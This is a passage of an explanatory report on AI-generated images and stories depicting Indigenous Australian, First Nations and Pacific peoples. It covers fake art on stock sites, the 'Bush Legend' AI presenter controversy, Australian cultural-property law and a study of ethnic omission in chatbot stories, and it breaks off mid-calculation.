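Museums have a practical interest in AI captioning. Te Papa's *Gen AI collection descriptions* (2025) reports a trial at New Zealand's national museum in which every AI-written description needed correction, though 80% needed only minor changes. Checking and correcting each description took about two minutes. The system had speculated about an "aura of history" when describing a worn pattern book, a phrase any editor could delete. The caption "Exotic African family" is harder to catch, because the editor would need to know that the people in the photograph are Kanak.

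Captions can also affect the pictures that later models generate. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on captions written by another model, because those captions described pictures in more detail than text from the web. If a captioning model labels a photograph of Kanak women as African, an image generator trained on that caption learns to associate the women's appearance with Africans rather than with the Kanak.

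## Generated images sold or shared as Indigenous art

Generated pictures of Indigenous people and designs reach the public through stock-image sites, online shops and social media, where viewers rarely see the prompt and may not know that a program made them. Indigenous artists in Australia, Canada and the Pacific complain that the images are wrong, that someone used existing work without permission, and that artists lose income. Each complaint can be valid on its own. A generated painting might be accurate and still depend on work taken without consent, and paying the artist would not correct a wrong design.

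### Designs that belong to someone

In *The problem with AI generated images*, an article for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, Okely explains that Aboriginal body markings are unique to each language group and can carry sacred knowledge. Aboriginal people cannot make up their own markings, because strict rules govern each design and how people apply it. Other rules limit who may share a story or paint in a certain style, and some artworks are only for men or only for women.

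Headdresses and crests can have similar restrictions. In many nations of the North American Plains, only people who have earned the right may wear an eagle-feather war bonnet. On the Pacific coast of Canada, families own crests and inherit the right to display them. A picture that shows the wrong person with a headdress or crest can misrepresent that person's rank or kinship as well as their nation.

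The Papuan headdress that McMullan and Stasiuk saw on a First Nations man is an error of this kind. They do not name the generator or report the prompt, so this single picture shows that the mix-up can happen but not how often it does. They also saw early versions of Midjourney produce what looked like African tribespeople from prompts for "Indigenous Australians".

### What Adobe Stock was selling

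Adobe Stock is a marketplace where contributors upload pictures and customers pay to use them. In *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (National Indigenous Times, 10 March 2025), Guenzler reported that the site had numerous AI-generated pictures labelled as Indigenous Australians. Some showed children with random markings on their faces and bodies. Others showed a man wearing a headband with a Native American-style design and a group of children who, according to the newspaper, looked South-East Asian. Several descriptions used "Aborigine", an outdated word that many Aboriginal people find offensive. The site also sold AI-generated "Aboriginal" artworks.

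The markings and the headband are better evidence of error than the children's faces, because nobody can reliably tell ancestry from a face. The newspaper did not count the pictures, so it is unclear how many there are. ChannelNews' *Fake AI Indigenous Art Rampant* reports 358,852 results for "aboriginal art" on Adobe Stock, but that search covers every kind of image, including any by Aboriginal artists.

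Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, told Guenzler that the pictures, which she called "Adobe fakes", take money from real artists. Contributors upload them, however, and may have made them with any company's generator. Adobe is responsible for what it accepts, how it describes the pictures and what it earns from them. Hannah McGlade, a Kurin Minang Noongar woman and a fellow at the UN human rights office, called the use of AI-generated stock images "entirely inappropriate" and suggested a boycott if Adobe did not act.

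Adobe replied that, unless marked as editorial only, its stock content reflects contributors' "creative vision" and "should not be interpreted as factual". Readers of a finished web page never see that disclaimer, though it is reasonable for much stock photography, where nobody expects a model in a lab coat to be a chemist. An earlier investigation by Crikey, an Australian news site, found that a government-funded mining skills body was publicising its work to make Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women more visible with a picture of a woman who does not exist, instead of one of the women it was supposed to promote.

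Adobe's answer also fits badly with its own guidelines, which, according to Crikey, required content about race and ethnicity to be "correctly represented". Creative vision does not explain the word "Aborigine", which is in the description rather than the picture.

When Crikey asked whether AI-made Indigenous art broke the guidelines, Adobe said it was continually auditing, evaluating and improving its collections. It later repeated this statement to Guenzler and added that it was exploring how to update its reconciliation plan (a public set of commitments to Indigenous Australians). Adobe did not promise to remove anything in either reply, and "Aborigine" was still in the descriptions when Guenzler's article appeared. It is unclear whether Adobe has since removed the pictures, changed the descriptions or tightened its rules.

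Adobe acted faster for the estate of the American photographer Ansel Adams. Smithsonian magazine's *Ansel Adams Estate Condemns Adobe for Selling AI-Generated Images* reports that the company responded the day after a public complaint and removed images imitating Adams, though the estate had complained privately since August 2023. Adobe's policy bans images made from prompts that name another artist or otherwise aim to copy one. A prompt for "Aboriginal dot painting" names no artist, so the policy protects an individual artist's style better than a style shared by a people.

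### A Wandjina on the wrong rock

In August 2025 several history-themed Facebook pages shared a picture of four people below a painted figure about six metres high on a sandstone cliff. The caption said the figure was a Wandjina that Indigenous Australians had painted thousands of years ago in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Wandjina are creation spirits associated with rain and are sacred to the Worrorra, Ngarinyin and Wunambal peoples. *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025), a fact-check for the news agency AAP, rated the claim false.

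Dirga consulted Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist who lives in the region, and the archaeologists Sven Ouzman and Lynley Wallis. Burgu and Ouzman pointed to specific differences:

| Feature | Wandjina paintings | The shared picture |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Usually inside rock shelters | An open rock face |
| Size and position | Up to 4 metres, typically horizontal | About 6 metres, upright |
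| Head | Large, with rays or a halo that represents clouds | No halo |
| Body | Large and usually decorated, with short arms and legs | Tall and thin |

The figure also has six fingers. Ouzman added that paint exposed to the weather was very unlikely to last thousands of years, and that academics would have rushed to publish a real find like this.

There is very strong evidence that this is not a Wandjina, but the evidence that AI made it is less direct. Nobody has identified the maker or the program, though one of the four people has an implausibly long arm and their faces are oddly blurred. Newer generators make fewer such mistakes. Without the extra finger and the long arm, a viewer would have to know where Wandjina paintings are found and what they look like.

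The caption also wrongly describes Wandjina as only the work of people thousands of years ago, which erases the custodians who are alive now. Ouzman calls Wandjina a living tradition, and Charlie Numbulmoore was painting them in 1971. Other posts presented the same picture, sometimes flipped, as an ancient discovery in India.

Burgu found the misuse of a sacred being disrespectful and upsetting. Ouzman explained that for its custodians, a Wandjina is an actual ancestral being in the rock, not a picture of one. A more accurate fake would not resolve this objection and might make it worse, because it would copy the being more closely without the custodians' permission. Crikey found a commercial example on Shutterstock, another stock site. The image's prompt asked for Wandjina together with Gwion Gwion figures, which belong to a separate tradition of Kimberley rock art.

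### Taking a picture and taking a style

The use of someone's work is easiest to prove when there is an original to compare. *The Cost of "Just Playing with AI"*, an article on the Pacific culture website The Coconet, describes two such cases. The Tongan artist Lucid Luca made a work inspired by the artist's birthplace of Lautoka, Fiji. Someone put it into an AI tool and posted the result, which had softer features and lighter skin and went viral before its removal. Someone also remade a picture by Gillian Dueñas, a Chamoru artist from Micronesia. The original celebrated the diversity of Pacific women and the region's seafaring history.

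The Coconet does not name the tools or the prompts, so it is unclear whether anyone asked for lighter skin. It could have happened without a request. Many generators let the user supply a picture, and the program then adds noise to it instead of starting from pure noise. With a noise share of s = 0.6, the formula for training gives:

xₜ = √0.4 · x₀ + √0.6 · ε ≈ 0.63 · x₀ + 0.77 · ε

This much noise leaves the composition mostly intact but removes details of the faces. The network fills them in with whatever was common in its training pictures, and the colours can shift too. Luca similarly explains that the tool learned from Western data.

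Luca objects both to the appropriation of the picture and to the changes made to it. Dueñas wanted the picture to strengthen ties between Pacific peoples and says the remake "severed me from my own storytelling", which it would have done even if the faces had been accurate.

Crikey reports that people are training AI on Indigenous art without the artists' permission. This is very likely, since most generators learn from pictures collected from the web without permission. But a generated dot painting may resemble hundreds of real ones, and nobody can tell from the picture alone which artists' work contributed to it. Guenzler reports fears that real designs were used to train the generators behind the Adobe pictures, and says Adobe had not explained how its models are trained. Adobe has said publicly that it trained its own generator, Firefly, partly on Adobe Stock, but that does not show which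 program made a contributor's picture.

Artists on Canada's west coast object to AI imitating a whole style. For *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026), Ha-Shilth-Sa interviewed sisters Koyah and Bayja Morgan-Banke, who work in formline, a method of drawing used by many coastal peoples in Canada and the United States. It is named after the line that connects everything in the design. Dozens of free generators now produce formline designs without paying artists or having to label the results.

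Koyah Morgan-Banke, from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, calls the output "formline vomit" and says few people realise how much culture the designs contain. Bayja Morgan-Banke, who taught her sister the method, thinks it should be illegal not to disclose AI use. Canada's national AI strategy, launched on 4 June 2026, includes work on watermarking generated content. A watermark would help buyers who want a human artist's work, but it would not give the artists payment or control over the style.

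The interview is good evidence of what these two artists object to. It includes no analysis of particular generated designs, so it cannot show what the programs get wrong about formline.

### How much income artists lose

Nobody has measured how much Indigenous artists lose to generated images. The available figures cover imitations that people made before image generators were common. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) cites estimates for 2019–20 from the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body. Sales of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and crafts were at least A$250 million that year, and buyers spent up to A$54 million on Indigenous-style products by non-Indigenous people. LSJ's *Fakes in the firing line* adds that these products made up more than half of all spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs.

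Crikey reports higher shares from the same inquiry. It says non-Indigenous people made 75% of Indigenous-style goods, 80% of the Indigenous-style images on one stock site and 60% of the listings on a print-on-demand marketplace. The share of goods and the share of spending can both be right if imitations are cheaper than genuine work. The market was therefore already full of imitations when AI made them much cheaper to produce.

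Someone who pays A$3.43 on Etsy for an "Aboriginal Art print" might never have bought an original, so the imitation may not have replaced a sale by an Aboriginal artist. A loss is more plausible when an organisation needs a picture anyway. Crikey found a generated dot painting on a University of Western Australia web page about a panel on the Voice referendum, the 2023 vote on an Indigenous advisory body to parliament. The university could have licensed a painting from an Aboriginal artist. The Coconet reports that Pacific businesses are also using generated logos in Pacific styles, often without hiring Pacific artists.

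According to EconoTimes, the National Association for the Visual Arts surveyed more than 890 Australian artists in July 2025, and over 80% believed that AI threatened their income, practice and moral rights. The survey covered visual artists in general and measured their beliefs about risk, not lost sales.

Generated images also harm artists in other ways. Up Here, a magazine about northern Canada, reports that viewers have wrongly assumed that the animator Koyczan's Indigenous-inspired work was AI-generated. Koyczan and other digital artists have had to post time-lapse footage of themselves working to prove they made their art. Koyah Morgan-Banke, who is also a model, competes with computer-generated models for jobs and says some contracts offer a flat fee for the right to make an AI version of a person. *Indigenous Artist Donita Large Speaks Out After AI-Generated Image Replaces Her Likeness*,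 published by Native News Online, describes news coverage of Large that used an AI-generated image in place of her likeness without her consent.

### What copyright leaves out

Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, or ICIP, is the Australian term for Indigenous peoples' rights in their heritage, knowledge and designs. The Office for the Arts' government page *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property rights* lists art, symbols, dance, languages, medicines, sacred sites and songlines (routes across the land that people remember through song). Using such material properly requires free, prior and informed consent, a principle that Indigenous data sovereignty applies to data. ICIP as a whole is not a legal right in Australia, and copyright and other existing laws protect only parts of it.

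Copyright has four gaps that matter here:

- It expires 70 years after the author's death, so it does not cover ancient rock art or designs handed down for centuries.
- It protects particular works and not styles. A new dot painting or formline design that copies no substantial part of an existing work probably does not infringe copyright, although copying pictures for training is a separate legal question.
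- It normally belongs to the individual artist. In a 1998 case about a painting by Johnny Bulun Bulun, an Australian court found that the artist had a duty to protect the Ganalbingu people's interests in the work, but that the Ganalbingu did not own the copyright.
- It requires a human author. As Okely points out, a generated image probably has no copyright, so any Indigenous design in it is left unprotected as well.

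Authors also have moral rights to be named, to stop anyone else being named as the author of their work, and to object to treatment of it that harms their reputation. Okely suggests that training on an artist's work without consent could infringe these rights. The argument is stronger when someone alters a recognisable picture and reposts it, as in the cases of Luca and Dueñas. It is much weaker for a generic dot painting, because no artist can show which work it came from.

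Australian consumer law prohibits false claims about who made a product. In 2019 a court fined Birubi Art A$2.3 million for passing off souvenirs made in Indonesia as the work of Aboriginal people. But the law does not ban imitations that sellers describe honestly. Adobe and Shutterstock put AI-generated labels on the pictures Crikey found, which makes a claim of deception harder to prove, even with "Aboriginal art" in the title.

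Marketplace rules vary just as much. eBay told Crikey that it bans unauthorised use of Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, no matter how the seller made the work. Etsy bans false claims that Indigenous people made an item, but only for North America, and it allows non-Indigenous sellers to offer "Indigenous-style" goods.

### The law Australia has promised

In 2023 the Australian government promised a separate law to protect First Nations knowledge and cultural expressions, and committed more than A$13 million over four years to developing it. According to the Office for the Arts' *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*, officials then held 43 public sessions in 38 places before consultation closed in June 2024. The government plans to legislate in stages, starting with fake art, merchandise and souvenirs. An eight-member working group, led by the Indigenous lawyer Terri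 Janke, is advising on the law. The Office for the Arts' *Working group to inform protection of First Nations art* describes the law's main purpose as recognising cultural rights and providing remedies that courts can enforce.

The law did not exist in late 2026. In August the Office for the Arts' *Reference documents stand-alone legislation* contained a fact sheet and a questionnaire, but no draft bill. In a mid-2026 submission, IP Australia, the government's patent and trade mark agency, called the law a "complex and long-term project". It proposed an ICIP strategy for the meantime, which might include a community-run database where outsiders could find out who owns a piece of knowledge and ask for permission. A study for the agency estimated that a new legal right would bring a net benefit of slightly more than A$1 billion over 20 years.

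A stage that covers fake art could help with the Adobe pictures, but that depends largely on its wording. A ban on false claims of Indigenous authorship would add little to consumer law. A rule that requires permission from a design's custodians could cover even a picture honestly labelled as AI-generated, but a court would still need to decide whose design it is when the picture mixes several styles.

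A 2024 treaty from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, will not fill the gap because it concerns patents based on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge, such as medicinal uses of plants, and not art. Australia has signed the treaty and is working on putting it into effect, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026).

The government is also considering how AI companies should pay for copyright material. In October 2025 it ruled out an exception that would have let them train on it for free, and in July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian art "without the artist's control", as MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *On our terms* reports. A parliamentary committee has since backed payment for creators, and *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) describes a law firm's early steps towards a possible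 class action.

In November 2026 the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an industry group that opposes statutory licensing, wrote that the government was considering it, among other options. Under a statutory licence, a company may use a work without asking if it pays a set fee. This could compensate a painter whose pictures were used for training, but it would not let the painter or their community keep a sacred design out. It also would not cover designs too old for copyright, including the rock paintings that the fake Wandjina imitated.

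## The Bush Legend videos and their invented Aboriginal presenter

In December 2025 Keagan Mason, a content creator in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, introduced "Jarren", an invented Aboriginal man who presented short videos about Australian wildlife on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the title Bush Legend. Unlike the invented Aboriginal people on Adobe Stock, Jarren had a name and spoke. Within weeks the accounts had about 200,000 followers. Aboriginal critics accused Mason of profiting from a made-up Aboriginal man. Few of their objections concern mistakes in the pictures, which makes this case different from those of the huts and headdresses.

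### From spoof news to wildlife

Jarren stands on red dirt in the outback and talks about a nearby snake or crocodile. He wears khaki in some videos, and jewellery and ochre body paint in others. A yidaki (didgeridoo) plays in the background, sometimes in a techno mix. He says "mate" and "crikey", and fans compared him with the late Steve Irwin, the Australian television presenter who handled crocodiles.

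Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country*, which the Indigenous Australian broadcaster NITV first published, lists 92,000 followers for Jarren on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok. The total is 206,000, but it counts people more than once if they followed him on more than one platform.

Before creating Jarren, Mason ran a satirical channel called Nec Minnit News. It used AI-generated Māori avatars to present made-up stories, according to Guenzler (2026) in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*. Several reports call Mason South African, but he told the New Zealand Herald that he is a New Zealander and has lived in the country for over 30 years.

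Criticism had spread on social media by 10 January 2026, when Mason posted a video in which Jarren responded to the criticism. That date comes from *Indigenous wildlife 'expert' goes viral over his videos on Australian native animals* (2026), an unsigned repost of a Daily Mail story. Articles by Indigenous academics and journalists followed over the next two weeks. The accounts' profiles already mentioned AI, so the articles publicised, but did not uncover, the fact that Jarren was AI-generated.

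According to the repost, Mason also renamed the Facebook and Instagram pages after himself, with a new Facebook profile picture of Jarren beside a white man in a New Zealand flag cap. The repost is a weak source, but an Instagram post reproduced in another article has Mason's name above the old Bush Legend handle. Mason kept the series going, and in Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind 'digital blackface' controversy revealed as living in NZ*, a reprint of the Herald's report, he stands by the videos and still charges subscribers $3.49 a month. No report mentions Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, or TikTok removing the accounts or penalising him. It is unclear whether the accounts are still active in late 2026.

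### What the labels said

Net FM's *Jarren is hailed the 'Indigenous Steve Irwin'* quotes the account description as saying "This page uses AI-generated visuals". Guenzler quotes vaguer wording, "digitally created for education & awareness", and suspects that Mason chose it to avoid saying "AI-generated". The two descriptions may come from different pages or different weeks. Some videos also had an AI watermark or a mention of AI in the caption, but many had neither, and people scrolling through a feed don't see the profile.

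Under Meta's guidance, as Guenzler reports it, the company may require an AI label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered. One example is a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, and a realistic video of a man talking beside a crocodile belongs in the same category. The rule does not cover still images, and there "may be penalties" for omitting a required label.

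Guenzler found that Mason did not put this label on his Facebook and Instagram videos. If that is right, Mason did not do what Meta asks. A line in the profile does not replace a label on each video. He told the Herald that his content had "always been clearly labelled", though elements of the presentation had changed over time. Watermarks on some clips would not show that he had applied Meta's label, since a video generator can add its own watermark.

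Guenzler thinks the videos got past Meta's checks because they look so realistic, but realism may matter less than that suggests. Meta's automatic labelling has relied heavily on hidden markers that AI programs put in their files, and editing a clip can remove those markers. TikTok also requires a label on realistic AI-generated video, but no report establishes how consistently Mason used one there.

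### Whether viewers believed in Jarren

Reporters agree that many followers took Jarren for a real man, and the Herald thought most did. Nobody surveyed them, so the evidence is their comments. One viewer wrote "He's a natural", and another told Jarren he had Steve Irwin's energy and a great voice to listen to. Someone who knew the character was generated could have written either comment, as people praise cartoon characters. Comments asking how close he was to the animals are better evidence, because the question only makes sense if he was there.

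People may be especially likely to believe fake animal videos. In Macquarie University's *Too good to be true*, a deepfake expert admits to having been fooled by one, probably because they hoped animals really did behave so spectacularly.

The comments are also a skewed sample. The National Indigenous Times, Guenzler's newspaper, says it confirmed that filters on Mason's pages deleted any comment calling the videos AI-generated. This would have made belief in the videos look more common than it was. It would probably also have made belief more common, since new viewers could not learn the truth from earlier ones. The newspaper does not explain in the article how it confirmed the filtering or when the filtering began. If the finding is correct, it is the strongest evidence against Mason's claim to have been open about the videos, because a filter for the word "AI", unlike a missing label,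 could not be an oversight.

### AI Blakface

Tamika Worrell, a Gamilaroi academic at Macquarie University in Sydney, uses the term "AI Blakface" for Indigenous personas that non-Indigenous people create with AI, often from stereotypes that mix several cultures. The term combines blackface, in which white performers darkened their skin to play Black characters, with "Blak", a spelling that many Aboriginal people use for themselves. Worrell uses it in *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*, which Live Science republished from The Conversation.

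Jarren's face, his body paint and the yidaki all suggest that he is an Aboriginal man who grew up with the animals he describes. Mason gains the trust that such a man might receive, even though he could make the videos without involving anyone who has that experience. This matters even in a video about a lizard. The Indigenous lawyer Terri Janke told 9News that the page breached protocols on who may speak for Country, a term that covers a people's land and waters and their ties to the life there.

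Worrell then asks who is accountable for what Jarren says. Relatives and Elders will hold an Aboriginal ranger to account for getting a story wrong or telling one that belongs to somebody else, but Jarren has no relatives or nation. Worrell infers from Mason's location in New Zealand that he probably has no connection to the communities whose likeness he uses. Aboriginal people live in New Zealand too, so this is uncertain, but Mason has not claimed any connection. When critics objected, he had Jarren tell them to "scroll and move on".

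Worrell calls the presenter's ochre and jewellery "shallow misappropriations" because a program generated them without the practices that give them meaning. Guenzler describes the paint as random. Nobody has published a comparison with the designs of any particular people, so some of the marks may copy real ones. Mason is open to criticism either way, because random marks treat a meaningful practice as decoration and real ones would need permission from the people they belong to. The videos also use the yidaki as the sound of wildlife everywhere on the continent, although the instrument comes from northern Australia and its name is a word of the Yolŋu people of Arnhem Land. This treats many cultures as one.

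It is fair to question the comparison with blackface, because minstrel shows ridiculed Black people, whereas Jarren is knowledgeable and likeable. An Aboriginal expert is also a better stereotype than the "hostile native" in the pictures that Leaver and Srdarov withheld. But Worrell sees the likeability as part of the harm. In Worrell's view, an invented man can be more "palatable" than real Indigenous people, and he lets viewers enjoy Indigenous culture without dealing with Indigenous people. Worrell read comments under the videos that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people, which can hurt the Indigenous viewers who read them.

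The remaining harm is economic. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* argues that invented personas take up space that Aboriginal creators need, and that those creators already have less money, equipment and visibility. This is plausible because feeds have limited room and platforms favour accounts that post constantly, which is easier without having to find and film real animals. But nobody has measured this effect or reported how many followers paid for a subscription. The OECD's *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* classes the harm as having already occurred, but an AI system wrote that assessment from news coverage, so it adds no evidence.

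### The wildlife defence

Mason told the Herald that Bush Legend is a wildlife storytelling project that does not speak for any cultural group, and that his characters do not represent any specific community. He said he was open to "respectful dialogue and collaboration within the wildlife and conservation space". In the January video, Jarren similarly described the channel as "simply about animal stories" and said he was not asking anyone for money, although the pages had been carrying requests for $2.99 a month (the Australian price).

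The defence is right that nobody owns the fact that a brown snake is venomous, and that a New Zealander is free to make videos about it, but this does not explain why the presenter is Jarren. The Torres Strait Islander musician Kee'ahn asked why a channel about animals needed the likeness of an Aboriginal man or yidaki music. If wildlife were the only point, Mason could have presented the videos himself, or generated a presenter who looked like him, without losing anything. If he would have lost viewers, then Jarren's apparent identity was helping to attract them, as Worrell says.

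The videos' educational value is also doubtful. Guenzler's article shows an AI-generated skeleton of a thylacine, an extinct marsupial predator, with bones where the soft ear flaps should be. Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide with 1.4 million followers, pointed out to NITV that the animals and encounters are also fake, and warned that people might copy Jarren's behaviour around deadly species. Tiahni Adamson of Bush Heritage Australia, a conservation charity, told 9News that misinformation can make animals seem more or less dangerous than they are. Nobody has systematically checked the facts in the videos, so it is unclear how many are wrong.

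### What the model supplied and what Mason chose

Mason has not published his prompts, and none of the reports names the programs he used. Still, the videos and the pages give a fair idea of who or what was responsible for each feature:

| Feature | Where it came from | Would a more accurate model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| An Aboriginal-looking presenter | Almost certainly Mason's choice | No |
| Yidaki music | Mason's choice, at least in part | No |
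| Pattern of the paint and jewellery | Probably the model, unless Mason specified it | It could fix the pattern but not the lack of permission |
| Red dirt and outback | Mason's prompt or a model default | Only if it was a default |
| Bones in the thylacine's ears | The model | Yes |
| Missing labels, comment filters, subscriptions | Mason | No |

Somebody chose the music, since the January video used a track titled "Didgeridoo Outback". It is harder to tell whether anyone chose the red dirt, because Leaver and Srdarov found that image tools often supply it for anything Australian. The ochre on Jarren's skin may also have been a default in the first video, but Mason accepted it once he had seen it and posted more clips with it.

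In the earlier cases, the model's associations caused most of the harm, as when a user asked for a house and got a hut. With the Bush Legend videos, the model apparently produced roughly what its user wanted, and most of the harm came from what the user chose to make.

A flawless Jarren would therefore not answer Worrell's objections. If he had the exact markings of one named people, he would still be a copy made without permission, as a more accurate fake Wandjina would be. More viewers would take him for a member of that people, so he would borrow more authority, and nobody would be any more accountable for it. A crude cartoon ranger would look much less real, but it would meet most of Worrell's objections if an Aboriginal community had designed it and could change or withdraw it.

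Other Indigenous people have reacted similarly to a different invented figure. In research described in *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) showed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants an AI-generated "Elder" as a provocation. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Indigenous Perspectives on AI Highlight Deep Concerns Over Accountability, Trust, and Power* (2026), participants strongly resisted the idea because Elders have relationships and responsibilities in their communities as well as knowledge. Better answers would not have given the AI "Elder" those relationships or responsibilities. However, an Elder has far more authority than a wildlife presenter, so people might object less to a character like Jarren. Worrell also helped run the study, so it is not fully independent support.

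### Consent and authenticity

In *AI Got No Dreaming*, written before Jarren appeared, Janke (2025) argues that AI can preserve languages and share stories if Indigenous people inform and lead the process. *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (Janke, 2026) lists six things for authors to consider, which still apply when AI has generated the text. They include whether the depiction is culturally accurate, whether the right people consented, whether Indigenous people took part in the decision to publish, and whether the work names those involved. In *CultureStrong Platforms*, a paper on Wikipedia and its sister sites, Janke, Wright and Langford (2026) likewise ask contributors to consider cultural authority and consent alongside accuracy.

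By these standards, someone could make an AI wildlife series ethically, but Janke told NITV that it would be "empowering to see real Indigenous rangers, not digital stand-ins". Although consent would remove the objection that Mason took something without asking, a generated presenter might still fill a job that a ranger could do.

Peter-Lucas Jones, the Māori chief executive of Te Hiku Media, told the Herald that a pretence is not authentic "even if it is smattered with facts", and that non-Indigenous people who make Indigenous content must engage with Indigenous people. Te Hiku Media has built its own speech recognition for the Māori language, so he is not objecting to the technology itself. Jones also said that viewers will always have some doubt about whether the information is true, because parts of the videos are AI-generated. Good sources could reduce that doubt but would not resolve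 his main objection, because Jarren would still not be an Aboriginal man.

Engaging Aboriginal people about Jarren would also have been difficult, because they give consent through particular families and nations, and Jarren belongs to none. Mason would first have had to decide whose Country Jarren came from, and then let the people of that Country decide whether the character should exist.

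## Native American and Pacific Islander characters in chatbot stories

People who ask a chatbot for a story often don't specify the characters' ethnicity, so the model fills it in. In 2023, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues in the United States collected 500,000 short stories from five chatbots to see which ethnicities the models would give the characters. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), they report searching the stories for four terms for Pacific Islanders and finding none. "Native American" appeared in 109 stories, and in most of those it referred to a topic for a history lesson.

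### A hundred prompts

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Google's PaLM 2 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. Between August and November 2023, each model, at its default settings, wrote 1,000 stories for each of 100 prompts. Every prompt was a request for a story of 100 words or less about an "American" person or pair of people, and none specified a race.

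The prompts covered 50 everyday situations: 15 in classrooms, 15 at work, and 20 between partners, friends or siblings. Each situation had a neutral version, such as "an American student who excels in science class", and a version that added someone who depends on the main character, such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". The researchers call the star student dominant and the struggling student subordinate. Likewise, a doctor is dominant and a patient subordinate, and a person who pays the bill is dominant and the friend who lets them is subordinate.

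All five models are now several generations old, so these are results about the chatbots of 2023.

### Two ratios

To measure omission, Shieh and colleagues used the neutral prompts and calculated a representation ratio:

representation ratio = a group's share of the characters ÷ its share of the US population

A ratio of 1 means that the group appears in proportion to its numbers, and 0.5 means that it appears half as often. For the prompts with two unequal characters, they calculated a subordination ratio:

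subordination ratio = a group's share of subordinate characters ÷ its share of dominant characters

Here a ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often among the people who need help.

The stories rarely mention a character's race, so the researchers inferred it from first names. For each name and race, they calculated a likelihood from records of real people:

likelihood = people of that race with the name ÷ all people with the name

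They then averaged the likelihoods over all the characters. In records of 27 million Florida voters, 83.1% of people called Sarah are White, so each Sarah in a story adds 0.831 to the White total and the rest to other groups, instead of counting entirely as White.

By this count, 71% to 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the type of story. Every minority group was underrepresented relative to its share of the population. Pacific Islander names had a median representation ratio of 0.66 in the workplace stories, the highest the paper reports for any minority.

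### What a first name cannot show

The ratio of 0.66 is weak evidence that the models produced two-thirds of the Pacific Islander characters that a fair set of stories would contain. Florida's voter records group Pacific Islanders with Asians, so the researchers used Wikipedia biographies of living people instead. Of the 706,165 people in that collection, 2,797 (0.4%) came from places on the researchers' list of Pacific countries and territories, so a first name that is equally common everywhere gets a Pacific likelihood of 0.4%.

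Pacific Islanders are 0.4% of the US population. If every character had a name whose bearers are 0.4% Pacific Islander, the ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1, which would count as perfect representation even if no character was recognisably Pacific Islander. The actual ratio was 0.66, so Pacific Islanders made up about 0.26% of the characters (0.66 × 0.4%). That share probably comes almost entirely from adding up the small likelihoods assigned to common names, because hardly any name in the neutral stories had a Pacific Islander likelihood above 24%.

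The list of places includes East Timor and Norfolk Island but leaves out Hawaii and Papua New Guinea, so the measure of "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" names draws on no one from Hawaii. It also includes Fiji, where many people are of Indian descent, so some Indian names count as partly Pacific. The 2,797 people have 1,808 different first names, so many of the likelihoods depend on one or two people.

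The voter records do have a category for Native Americans, but many Native Americans share first names with other Americans. One of the stories is about Ben, a Native American student who is brilliant at economics. The researchers' figures classify the name Ben as 74.2% White. A model could therefore write many more Native American characters named Ben or Sarah, and the representation ratio would hardly change.

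Shieh and colleagues report that almost no name in the neutral stories had a Native American likelihood above 10%, and they treat this as evidence that the stories omit Native American characters. It might be, but they do not report how many real Native American voters have names above that threshold. If few do, a fair set of stories would also contain few such names.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in a later version of the paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*. They say a better method would need a national collection of names that also records membership of Indigenous communities, and they know of none.

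The models produced no distinctive Native American or Pacific names, so the researchers left both groups out of the calculation behind the study's most striking result. For that calculation, they computed the subordination ratio many times, raising the minimum likelihood for including a name each time, and took the median. In Claude 2.0's classroom stories, male characters with Latino names were about 1,300 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star. Shieh and colleagues write in a 2025 conference abstract that the harms affect every non-dominant group they studied, including Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders, but the ratios in the hundreds and thousands are for other groups.

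### Searching for the words themselves

Since names revealed so little, the researchers also searched all 500,000 stories for words that identify a group. This is much better evidence, although the numbers are small. The table shows how many stories they found and, where they report it, the roles of the characters:

| Search term | Stories | Neutral | Dominant | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
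| Native American | 109 | 17 | 19 | 8 |
| Inuit | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Navajo | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cherokee | 7 | – | – | – |
| Choctaw | 1 | – | – | – |
| Cheyenne, Lumbee, Muscogee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alaska Native, Tlingit, Yup'ik | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, Samoa, Chamorro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study found no matches for its four Pacific Islander terms, but it could have missed some characters. A search for "Native Hawaiian" misses a character described only as "Hawaiian", and the researchers, who call their list non-exhaustive, did not search for Tongans or Māori. Stories this short also seldom state anyone's ethnicity. Still, if the models had regularly identified characters as Pacific Islanders, at least one of the four terms would probably have appeared in half a million stories. This absence is erasure, and it is the study's only result about Pacific Islanders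 that does not depend on guessing characters' identities from their names.

The subordination ratio for "Native American" is easy to work out by hand. Half of the stories, 250,000, have one dominant and one subordinate character:

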